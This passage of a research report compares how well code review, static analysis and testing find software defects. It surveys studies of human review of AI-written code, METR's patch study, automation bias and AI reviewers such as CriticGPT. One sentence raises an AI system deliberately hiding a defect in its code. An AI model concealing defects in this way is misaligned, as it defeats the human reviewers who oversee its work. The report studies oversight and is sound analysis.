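| Handles errors poorly | 47 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Breaks rules of good structure | 46 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Makes the code harder to maintain | 613 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| **All defects** | **769** | **76%** | **20%** | **4%** |

The tools found 76 percent of all the defects, close to Jones's average, but most of these were problems such as unused variables. The tools found 12 (19 percent) of the 63 defects that crashed the program or gave a wrong result.

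The table also understates how well the review did. Three developers, including the author, read a single project of about 3,000 lines without preparing, while the tools and tests covered about 123,000 lines. The reviewers still found 26 of the 63 most serious defects, one more than the tests did.

The tools and the tests found no defects in common. All eight crash defects that the tools found were database connections that the program opened and never closed. Ordinary tests don't reveal these because the program fails only under heavy use. In the project that had a review, the tools found no type of defect that the reviewers had missed, but they found more defects of some types. For example, they found seven unused variables, and the reviewers found one. Running static analysis before a review could therefore save the reviewers some work.

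Checking false alarms can use up the time that static analysis saves. On average, about two-thirds of the warnings were false alarms, but the rate ranged from 31 percent for one tool to 96 percent for another. When looking for code that wrongly ignores the result of a function, one tool gave four warnings, all correct, while another gave 693, of which four were correct.

### Static analysis on recorded bugs

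In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three widely used static analysis tools on 15 Java projects containing 594 known bugs that developers had later fixed. They then checked by hand whether each warning that seemed to match a bug actually described it. Together, the three tools found 4.5 percent of the bugs, or about 27.

In the example that starts with 100 defects, static analysis removed 25 percent of the defects that reached it, and 15 survived testing. The number of survivors would rise to 19 if static analysis removed only 4.5 percent, which is Habib and Pradel's figure, and fall to 3 if it removed 85 percent, which is Jones's.

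The 4.5 percent figure may understate the share of defects that static analysis detects in general. The bugs came from an enlarged version of the collection that Just and colleagues began, which includes a fault only if a test can expose it. This favors failures in the program's behavior over the maintenance problems that static analysis tools find easily. If the developers had already used such tools, they would also have fixed some bugs too early for the collection to include them.

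*An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) summarises earlier research which found that static analysis tools miss most real bugs. According to that research, the tools have no rule for some of these bugs, while others, like the one in the price function, depend on what the particular program is for.

Later tests of such tools have had better results on narrower kinds of defect. In *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019), SpotBugs located about 12 percent of single-statement bugs. But the researchers had turned on every warning, including the least certain, and the tool reported more than 200 million possible bugs. They also counted any warning on the right line as a success, even if it was about something else.

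*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) reports that six static analysis tools for C missed between 47 and 80 percent of 192 real vulnerabilities. Combining the tools' warnings reduced the share missed to between 30 and 69 percent. The paper also argues against testing tools on artificially inserted bugs, which are usually small changes to one instruction and relatively easy to detect.

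Static analysis could find more defects if people wrote more rules. Mehrpour and LaToza (2022) turned problems that human reviewers had found into rules and concluded that tools might be able to detect as many as three-quarters of all bugs (described in Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?*, 2023). This is an estimate of what is possible, and a rule written after a reviewer finds a bug can only help catch similar bugs later.

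### Repairs that add defects

A bad fix is a repair that introduces a new defect. For example, a programmer might correctly remove the "- 1" from the price function's loop condition but also change "<" to "<=". The loop then runs once too often and tries to read a price that doesn't exist.

If a stage finds a share e of the defects, and a share b of the repairs each add a new one, the stage leaves

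1 − e × (1 − b)

of the defects it started with. Jones uses 7 percent for b in one of his examples. With that value, the three stages leave 18 of the original 100 defects instead of 15. If one repair in five added a defect, they would leave 25.

Defects from bad fixes are also harder to remove. By Jones's averages, projects remove 70 percent of them before release, the lowest share for any of his five sources of defects, and bad fixes account for about 16 percent of the defects that customers receive. This is probably because a defect introduced during the last round of testing comes too late for the earlier checks to catch. Fagan required the moderator to check each correction, which was a way to catch bad fixes early.

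Jones's example underestimates how many defects survive testing because of an arithmetic error. He starts with 5,000 defects and ends with 613 after four stages of testing. But at three of the stages he subtracts the new defects from the number remaining instead of adding them, and at the other he leaves them out. Adding them at every stage gives about 835, a third more than he reports.

### Why testing looks better after a weak review

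A stage's results depend on which defects the earlier stages missed. The next table uses the same 60 easy and 40 hard defects, and the testers are equally good in every row.

| Before testing | Defects left for testers | Found by testers | Testers' detection rate | Defects that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Static analysis | 75 | 34 | 45% | 41 |
| Review and static analysis | 35 | 7 | 20% | 28 |

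Adding the review cuts the testers' detection rate from 45 to 20 percent, because the reviewers have already removed most of the easy defects. A manager who saw only the testers' results might conclude that they had become careless, or that the project no longer needed so much testing. In *Efficiency Analysis of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2004) likewise notes that order affects comparisons of methods used in sequence, because the earlier ones typically reveal more faults.

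According to Wagner's survey, inspections found 92.7 percent of all known defects in the space shuttle's software, and testing found 7.2 percent. This is the lowest figure for testing in the survey, but inspections had left only 7.3 percent of the known defects to find, so testing found nearly all of those that remained.

Jones assumes the opposite of this effect in his example of a high-quality project. Inspections remove 85 percent of 4,500 defects, and each of the four later testing stages finds 40 to 47 percent of the remaining defects. In his example without inspections, the same four stages find only 35 to 42 percent. He attributes the higher rates to the inspections and a more disciplined way of developing software. He may be right, since clearer designs may be easier to test.

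But if the inspectors had already found most of the easy defects, the testers should have found a smaller share of the rest. With bad fixes added correctly, Jones's rates leave about 91 defects, an efficiency of 98 percent. If each stage of testing found only half the share he assumes, about 315 defects would survive, an efficiency of 93 percent.

### Releasing twice as much code

The number of defects that a project releases also depends on how much code it writes:

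defects released = KLOC × defects per KLOC × (1 − efficiency)

At 20 defects per KLOC and an efficiency of 85 percent, a project that writes 100 KLOC releases 300 defects. If it writes 200 KLOC at the same density and efficiency, it releases 600. To still release only 300, it would have to raise its efficiency to 92.5 percent. An added stage, such as an AI reviewer, could do this by removing half the defects that survive the existing stages.

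Reviewers may well find a smaller share of the defects if the amount of code doubles and they have no more time. Suppose they read twice as fast and find 40 percent of the defects instead of 60, while static analysis and testing still remove 25 and 50 percent of what reaches them. Then 22.5 percent of the defects survive, and the project releases 900 defects, three times as many as before the code doubled.

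## What do reviewers find in the lighter code review used today?

About three-quarters of the problems reviewers raise concern how easy the code is to read and change, and about a quarter concern what it does. That ratio doesn't show how many defects reviewers miss. When researchers planted defects in short changes, reviewers found about half of them, about the same share as readers in the older experiments, but they found far fewer of some kinds they weren't looking for.

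### How a change gets reviewed

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, describe the procedure at Google, where developers made about 20,000 changes each working day:

1. The author writes or edits some code.
2. The author checks the differences between the old and new versions in a web tool, which also shows warnings from static analysis, and sends the change to a reviewer.
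3. The reviewer reads the differences and attaches comments to particular lines.
4. The author revises the code or replies to the comments.
5. The reviewer approves the change, and the author merges it.

Automated tests also run before the merge, and the author has to override any failure explicitly. The table compares this procedure with formal inspection. Its figures for Fagan's method and for Lucent come from earlier sections.

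| | Formal inspection | Review at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Fagan's team of four, with assigned roles | Usually one |
| Amount of code | Up to 300 lines per meeting | Median of 24 changed lines |
| Preparation and meeting | Both | Neither |
| Time to complete | About ten working days at Lucent | Median of under 4 hours |

The main advantage of lighter review is that people can review all their code. The columnist in Communications of the ACM wrote that inspections were the best way to remove errors, but that most companies did few or none because they took so much time and effort. If defects are spread evenly, a company that inspects the most important fifth of its code and finds 70 percent of the defects there has found 14 percent of the total. A lighter review that finds only 35 percent of defects but covers all the code finds two and a half times as many.

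One loss is that nobody has to show that they have read the code. In Fagan's inspections, a reader paraphrased every piece of logic aloud. At Google, most changes have one reviewer and receive no comments apart from the approval. An approval without comments could mean the reviewer read a correct change carefully or barely looked at it.

Reviewers also see less of the surrounding program. If a programmer adds a checkout page that calls the price function from the first section, the reviewer sees the new call but may never open the other file, which contains the faulty loop.

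Google's reviewers don't seem to rush. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing four changes, or roughly 40 minutes per change. But a few large changes may take up much of that time, and the measured time includes pauses of up to ten minutes.

### What the comments are about

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the findings of nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by student groups. They separated functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, from "evolvability" defects, which make the code harder to understand or modify. A badly named variable is an evolvability defect. In the sense used so far, it is a maintainability problem rather than a defect, because it doesn't make the program depart from what was required.

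Excluding false alarms, maintainability problems made up 77 percent of the company's findings and 85 percent of the students' findings. At the company, more than half of these problems were about structure, such as code that belonged in another module or that the program never used. About a third involved names, comments and other documentation, and roughly a tenth involved layout.

*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar ratio, 75 to 25, for more than 1,400 changes that programmers made to code under review in two projects.

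Formal inspections apparently produced the same mixture of maintainability findings and functional defects, and most of the older research counted only the functional defects. The company's reviewers read the code beforehand and then held a meeting, usually for 30 to 90 minutes, so their results don't show that reviewers stopped looking for defects when reviews became lighter. Mäntylä and Lassenius also cite a study by Siy and Votta of 130 code inspections, in which 60 percent of the findings concerned maintainability, 18 percent were functional defects and 22 percent were false alarms. Without the false alarms, the maintainability share is again 77 percent.

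Testing before the review also affects the ratio. Both the company's programmers and the students had tested their code, which presumably removed some functional defects but left the maintainability problems.

A comment about maintainability can even lead the author to remove a defect that nobody has noticed. For example, a reviewer of the price function might point out that the language has a built-in function for adding up a list. If the author replaces the loop with it, the total will include the last price, which the loop skipped, but the review record will show only a style suggestion.

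These comments can be valuable in themselves. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same job. Adding a feature to the less well-structured one took 28 percent longer, and fixing errors in it took 36 percent longer. The benefit is small for a program that nobody will change again.

### What developers expect

Developers still say they review code mainly to find defects. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft in 2012, and 44 percent ranked finding defects as their first reason. Improving the code came second, with 39 percent.

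Bacchelli and Bird then classified 570 comments from Microsoft's review tool. Code improvements made up 29 percent of them. Only 14 percent were about defects, fewer than the questions and answers about what a change was meant to do. Most of the defect comments were about simple logic errors, such as overlooking an unusual input. Only 5 of the 570 comments were about security.

The 14 percent is a share of comments, not a detection rate. The sample may also underrepresent defects, because Bacchelli and Bird drew it from discussions with at least two comments. This excluded cases where a reviewer pointed out an obvious error and the author fixed it without replying.

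They argue that the gap exists because finding defects requires more understanding than the other purposes of review. Developers rated it as needing the most understanding, and 91 percent said they took longer to review files they didn't know. Several interviewees complained about reviewers who commented on formatting because it was easy. A reviewer who is new to the code may not know enough to ask whether a change breaks an assumption elsewhere, and so may have little to comment on except names and spacing.

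The employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to find defects. In a survey of 44 developers whose code had recently been reviewed, all agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but only two said the comments on their change had found a bug.

Nobody knows how many bugs the 44 changes contained, so the two that reviewers found may be most of them, or fewer than reviewers should have found. At Google's median change size, 44 changes total about 1,000 lines.

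### Review and later defects

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined whether code that received less review had more defects after release in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Coverage is the share of changes that anyone reviewed, and participation is how actively reviewers took part. They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional post-release defects per component, and low participation with up to five.

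The larger figure for participation is consistent with the concern about silent approvals, since a change can count as reviewed even if hardly anyone discussed it. A longer version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), also found a link between software quality and reviewers' expertise in the part of the program under review.

These are associations, and a team in a hurry may both write worse code and skip reviews. *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review at Sony Mobile* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) used the same measures at a company and found no relationship between them and defects. Counting reviews and comments may be a poor way to measure how carefully people read.

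### Experiments with known defects

Researchers can directly measure what reviewers miss by planting defects in code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. The review tool showed the old and new code side by side, and the instructions didn't mention security.

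Every participant reviewed a change that contained one of two vulnerabilities and an ordinary bug that affected an unusual case. In one version, the program pasted an employee number supplied by the user into a database command. An attacker could enter text that changes what the command does, a well-known attack called SQL injection. In the other version, the program accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

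| Defect | Found in the first review | Found by the end, after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Ordinary bug | 76 of 146 (52%) | 76 of 146 (52%) |

Both vulnerabilities come from failing to check what the user enters, and reviewers could see everything they needed in the changed code. Yet they were three times as likely to find the SQL injection, which appears in textbooks, as the unchecked quantity. People who found the SQL injection often said they recognised it. The unchecked quantity has no such familiar pattern, so a reviewer has to consider what a dishonest user might type.

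After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection now found it, compared with about one in seven of those who had missed the unchecked quantity. Lack of attention therefore explains many of the misses for the SQL injection, but not most of those for the unchecked quantity.

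Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second reading. The warning may have redirected people's attention rather than made them more careful in general, although some may have noticed the bug and seen no reason to report it. Eight people who missed the unchecked quantity thought the ordinary bug was the vulnerability.

Reviewers may not realise how rarely they think about security. In a survey by Braz and Bacchelli (2022), only 9 developers mentioned security when asked what they focused on during review. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it.

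Reviewers can miss vulnerabilities even when they are looking specifically for them. In an earlier experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite as evidence of low effectiveness, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to raise more false alarms, so an organisation that picks reviewers by how many real vulnerabilities they report may have more false alarms to check.

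### Comparison with the older reading experiments

Participants in the 2021 experiment found 142 of a possible 292 defects (49 percent) on the first reading, counting both versions of the change. That is close to the older results, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Material | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basili and Selby, professionals | Whole programs of 147 to 365 lines | About 60% |
| Juristo and colleagues, students | Whole programs of 146 to 209 lines | 47% |
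| Baum and colleagues | Small change | 59% |
| Baum and colleagues | Large changes | 35% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Change of about 140 lines | 49% |
| Braz's checklist experiment, no special instructions | 160 lines with two vulnerabilities | 12% |

The agreement is partly luck. If the researchers had given every participant the unchecked quantity vulnerability, instead of dividing them between two vulnerabilities, the rate would have been about 37 percent instead of 49 percent. The last row of the table shows how low the rate can go when the only defects are ones that reviewers don't have in mind.

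Still, the newer experiments don't suggest that people read short pieces of code much worse in a modern review tool than on paper in the 1980s. Detection rates may well be lower in ordinary reviews than in the experiments. The 2021 results exclude participants who entered no comments, while most reviews at Google have no comments.

### Is code review for finding defects?

The essay *What Is Code Review For?* argues that automated tests and other tools should catch bugs, because people tire too quickly and overlook too much to do it reliably. In this view, reviewers should teach colleagues how the team works, learn from them in return, and notice when the same type of bug keeps appearing, so that someone can write a test for it.

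The blog Entropic Thoughts takes the opposite position, citing a 2003 book for the claim that code review finds an additional 60 percent of defects with only 15 percent more time. Given its age, the figure may describe reviews that were more formal than those most teams hold now.

The essay is right that reviewers aren't reliable. In the experiments, they missed about half of the defects in a short change, so review can't be the only safeguard. But finding the other half is still useful if tests and tools would have missed those defects. *What are code reviews really good for?*, a post on a research blog, quotes a study of seven open-source projects in which tools could accurately detect 38 percent of the defects that reviewers had identified. A person would presumably still need to find most of the rest.

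Finding defects and sharing knowledge also support each other. The developers at Microsoft said that reviewers who know the code find subtler defects. Reviewing is one way to get to know it. At Google, developers had seen far more files by writing and reviewing code than by writing alone. A team that reviews mainly to share knowledge may therefore become better at finding defects over time.

However, people tend to find what they are looking for. If a team tells its reviewers to leave bugs to the tests, they will probably report fewer bugs. Basili's group at NASA suspected a similar effect when its own developers read code. A company that counts a reviewer's approval as evidence that a change is correct should at least ask the reviewer to check that it is.

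## How well do people review code written by AI?

There is little direct evidence on what share of the defects in AI-written code people find. In recent experiments, telling reviewers that an AI had written the code changed their judgments little, but these experiments mainly measured ratings, eye movements and approvals rather than detection rates. The older experiments are therefore still the best starting point, although several features of AI-written code could make its defects easier or harder to find.

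### The same code with a different label

Researchers can show all reviewers the same code and tell only some of them that AI was involved. Any difference between the two groups' reviews then comes from what they were told.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft software engineers review four pieces of code. Three came from earlier experiments and contained two or four seeded bugs each. An AI system wrote the fourth, which had no seeded bugs. A message with each piece said either that AI had helped generate the code or that it had not, and the review page presented the author as a junior or a senior engineer.

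The AI label had no detectable effect on how people rated the code or its author. But engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from a senior colleague. Nearly all the participants used AI to write code themselves, so people less accustomed to it might react differently. Some participants may also have overlooked the AI label, which would have hidden any effect.

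Butler and colleagues didn't report how many of the seeded bugs the engineers found. Some participants left no comments even on code with seeded bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one comment.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers had inserted faults and labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool. Participants spent up to 60 percent longer looking at a passage when it had the label, but their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length, which suggests they didn't read it more closely. The researchers chose not to measure how many faults participants found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code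 found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped.

A third experiment comes closer to measuring what reviewers miss. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 people to accept or reject a proposed code revision that was either correct or incorrect. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the revision as proposed by a person or by an AI system had no statistically supported effect.

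*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks largely on its own. The participants were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the problem. For the price function from the first section, a generic check would be to run the program and see that it returns a number. A more useful check would be to add up three prices by hand and compare the result with the program's total. The participants' overconfidence resembles that of the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment.

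An older experiment, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), did find that participants who were told a language model had written the code were better at checking and repairing it than those who weren't told. It had only 28 participants, all students. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) summarises an even earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Those participants were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's.

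### Patches that pass their tests

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, took the patches from runs of five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with automated tests that check whether a patch solves each one.

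The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. Nobody told them which patches came from AI systems. They reviewed on GitHub as usual, except that they couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed tests.

The maintainers approved only about a third to a half as many AI patches as had passed the tests. They also approved just 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided the approval rate for each model's patches by 68 percent to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. An approval rate of 34 percent, for example, becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, METR concluded that roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

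Passing the tests was therefore poor evidence that a patch was ready to merge. Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions, which these tests don't cover. In other cases the maintainers said the patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code. If they were right, the tests had missed a defect. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR looked for this in a small sample and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 problems.

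The results for the human patches show how much reviewers' decisions vary. The projects had accepted all 47, yet the four maintainers asked for changes to about 15. Most of these disagreements were probably minor, since the maintainers rated about 85 percent of the human patches as at least 80 percent ready. They were also reviewing old problems without their usual tools. Still, one reviewer's rejection is weak evidence that a change contains a defect.

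The 68 percent is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The maintainers' true approval rate for such patches could plausibly be 55 or 81 percent. If they approve 34 percent of a model's patches, the model's adjusted figure would be 62 percent at the lower rate and 42 percent at the higher one, instead of 50.

METR's adjustment allows for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad patches that they approve. Suppose they approve 68 percent of the good patches and 20 percent of the bad ones, and 34 percent overall. Then only 29 percent of the patches are good:

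0.68 × 0.29 + 0.20 × 0.71 = 0.34

In the experiments with known defects, reviewers missed about half of them, so maintainers may well have approved some bad patches. Nobody knows how many, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the study.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI systems can do. The agents had one attempt at each problem, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review comments. The models are also out of date. According to Kadam, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97 percent by September 2026. METR's study doesn't show how maintainers would judge patches from newer systems.

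### Do AI systems make different defects?

Reviewers find some kinds of defect more easily than others, so their detection rate could change if AI systems produce a different mix of defects than people do. The evidence on that mix comes from code, but it mostly counts defects flagged by automated tools, not defects that people had confirmed.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. They took functions from public projects, removed their written descriptions and gave these to three language models, which wrote their own versions. They then ran static analysis tools on all the code and sorted the tools' rules into standard classes of defect.

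The AI-written code had more unused parts, leftover debugging code and variable assignment errors. The human code had more complicated control flow, more flaws in its algorithms and more cases of poor error handling. The models produced about 22,000 more defective samples than people in Java and about 4,000 fewer in Python. They produced more samples with security vulnerabilities in both languages.

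Basili and Selby's readers found 65 percent of initialization defects and 43 percent of control defects. At those rates, they would find 54 percent of the defects in a program with equal numbers of each, and about 61 percent if four-fifths were initialization defects. By this rough calculation, the change in mixture adds 7 points, which is small compared with the 46-point difference between the easiest and hardest programs in the same experiment.

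The tools' warnings may not reflect the defects that matter most to a reviewer. For example, Cotroneo and colleagues classed a rule against too many nested blocks under algorithm defects, although such nesting makes code harder to follow, not wrong. Static analysis also tends to miss logic errors like the one in the price function, so an AI system could make more or fewer of them without changing these counts.

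*AIRA* (2026) looked for a narrower problem called fail-soft code, which continues after an error instead of reporting it. Suppose someone rewrites the price function to treat any price it can't read as 0. A list with a damaged entry then produces a believable total and no error message. Automated checks reported 0.435 serious findings per file in 955 AI-attributed files, compared with 0.242 in 955 similar human ones. A tester could easily miss such a defect because the output looks normal, but a reader can see the line that discards the error. If the pattern holds, reading code would become more important relative to testing it.

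Companies that sell review tools, such as CodeRabbit, publish their own counts of defects in AI-written code. These counts need further checking, because each company usually counts whatever its own tool flags, and nobody knows how many defects the tool missed. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports on a study of 3.52 million changes at an unnamed technology company, where AI-generated changes led to 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked a merge. Those changes may have had more defects, or reviewers there may have been stricter with them.

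All of this concerns accidental defects, and one that an AI system had hidden on purpose could be much harder to find.

### Fluent code that has already passed its tests

A coding agent can run tests and fix its code before anyone else sees it. This removes many of the easy defects, so reviewers will probably find a smaller share of the defects that remain.

The program from the section on combined stages, with 60 easy and 40 hard defects, shows how large the effect could be. A reviewer who finds 90 percent of the easy defects and 15 percent of the hard ones would find 60 percent of all the defects before testing. Testing leaves 15 easy defects and 35 hard ones, and the same reviewer would then find about 19 of those 50, or 38 percent. Human programmers usually test their code before review too, so the drop isn't specific to AI-written code. A reviewer who expects to find half of the defects,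 as in the old experiments, may be too optimistic about any code that has passed good tests.

The tests may also be defective. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the history of a program written entirely by an AI system. In 15 of the 105 cases in which the system wrote code, it introduced an error and corrected it before saving the work to the project's history. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the code itself. The other three occurred because the system did not update the tests after a correct change. The study covers only one project and only errors that were caught, but it suggests that reviewers should read the tests as well as the code.

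Even good tests often check only the intended behaviour. Kadam cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which researchers successfully attacked around half of the AI-written programs that passed their functional tests.

It is harder to establish whether polished code makes reviewers careless. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which respondents described how hard it is to check plausible code without reliable knowledge of the project. But polish could also help reviewers. Cotroneo and colleagues found that AI-written code was generally simpler than human code, and participants in Singh and colleagues' study accepted fewer incorrect revisions when the code was simple. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of polish separately from that of simplicity.

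### Without an author to question

A reviewer who doesn't understand a colleague's code can ask what it was meant to do, but the person who submitted AI-written code may not know. In Rahman, Alam and colleagues' survey, 29.3 percent of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6 percent for human-written code. These figures come from respondents' own accounts, not from observations of their reviews.

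This difference gives little reason to lower the detection rates from the controlled reading experiments. Participants in Basili and Selby's experiments and in Braz and colleagues' couldn't question an author either, so their detection rates of about half already describe people who had only the code and some written information. The loss is greater compared with Fagan's inspections, where the designer and coder attended the meeting.

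The instructions someone gave the AI system may partly replace the author's explanation. Khojah and colleagues showed these instructions beside the labelled code, and 14 of the 32 participants used them, either as requirements to check the code against or as documentation. But instructions are less useful when they are incomplete. A reviewer who reads "Add up the prices" can tell that the price function is wrong, but not what it should do when a price is missing.

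### Trust and fading attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from tasks other than code review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in aviation, medicine and data labelling. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

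*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four all used experts on tasks that suited their work, while several of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. Professional reviewers are more like the experts, though a developer with a long queue of changes also has a reason to avoid extra effort.

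Developers report being more suspicious of AI-written code. In a survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-written one.

Reviewers' behavior may change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent less in comments on particular lines. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period in the same projects. The typical size of the agents' pull requests stayed the same, so smaller changes don't explain the rise.

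This evidence comes from real code, but it doesn't show that reviewers missed more defects. They may have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those, or stopped making comments that led to nothing. An hour-long label experiment can't detect this kind of change, so the results from Microsoft don't contradict this evidence.

Reviewers could also become less attentive if defects are much rarer than they were in the old experiments. If one change in 20 contains a defect and a reviewer finds half of these defects, the reviewer finds one in every 40 changes on average. A typical developer at Google, who reviews four changes a week, would then find one every ten weeks.

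People may read less carefully after weeks without finding anything, but the experiments on AI-written code didn't vary how common defects were, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown. Research has found that people who monitor automated systems tend to overlook problems the system doesn't flag, which supports the idea only indirectly.

### Twice as many pull requests

AI systems also increase the amount of code that needs reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) studied 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate" (the subtitle's term). The number of pull requests roughly doubled, while the share that reviewers merged and the share later reverted (undone after the merge) stayed flat.

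The flat revert rate is some evidence against a surge of changes that failed badly soon after the merge. But the rate is a percentage, so twice as many pull requests still led to about twice as many reverts. Developers also often fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and the revert rate doesn't include those defects or any that nobody has noticed.

The merge rate could also stay flat while reviews got much worse. In this made-up example, each pull request has at most one defect, and reviewers reject a pull request only if they find a defect in it.

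| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Pull requests with a defect | 100 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 50% | 25% |
| Pull requests merged | 950 (95%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Merged with a defect | 50 | 300 |
| Merged and later reverted | 10 (about 1%) | 20 (about 1%) |

The merge and revert rates don't change, but six times as many defects get into the program. Both rates would also stay the same if code and review quality had not declined, so they can't distinguish between the two cases.

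*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI output, how serious any defects were, and whether people found them during review, before release or after release. A company could use these records to calculate at least a rough detection rate.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite studies of public projects in which many pull requests by AI agents received no human review, so reviewers could not catch any defects in them.

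Companies are tempted to hurry or skip reviews because reading large amounts of AI-generated code takes many people. Kemerer and Paulk's study of small programs supports a limit of 200 lines an hour. If AI systems produce 10,000 lines a day, reading everything once at that rate takes 50 hours a day, or two hours each for 25 people. If each person spent 2.6 hours a week on reviews, as a typical developer at Google does, it would take about 96 people. Having a second person read everything independently would double these numbers.

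Suppose a company produces 10,000 lines of code a day and has ten reviewers, who can each spend two hours a day reviewing it. At 200 lines an hour, they could read 4,000 lines and would have to ignore the rest. If they found half of the defects in what they read, and defects were spread evenly, they would find 20 percent of the total. At 500 lines an hour, they could read everything. Participants in a study by Baum and colleagues read one large change at about that speed and found 35 percent of its defects.

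On these figures, reading everything quickly finds more defects unless the 4,000 lines contain more than 70 percent of them. But Baum and colleagues' participants read for about an hour, and only once. People who had to read 1,000 lines every day might not keep finding 35 percent of the defects. If the AI systems doubled their output again, the same ten reviewers would each have to read 1,000 lines an hour.

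## Do AI reviewers find what people miss?

AI reviewers, language models that read code or a plan and report defects, find some defects that people have missed. In one company's records, three models found between 18 and 53 percent of the vulnerabilities that earlier checks had missed. But AI reviewers also raise false alarms, so people have to check which of the reported defects are real.

### Planted bugs in short programs

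OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with people. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to use only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

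Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. The contractors who planted the bugs chose them in a way that should have put AI critics at a disadvantage, so the choice of bugs doesn't explain this result.

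McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because some didn't know the Python libraries involved. They expect some people could beat the models.

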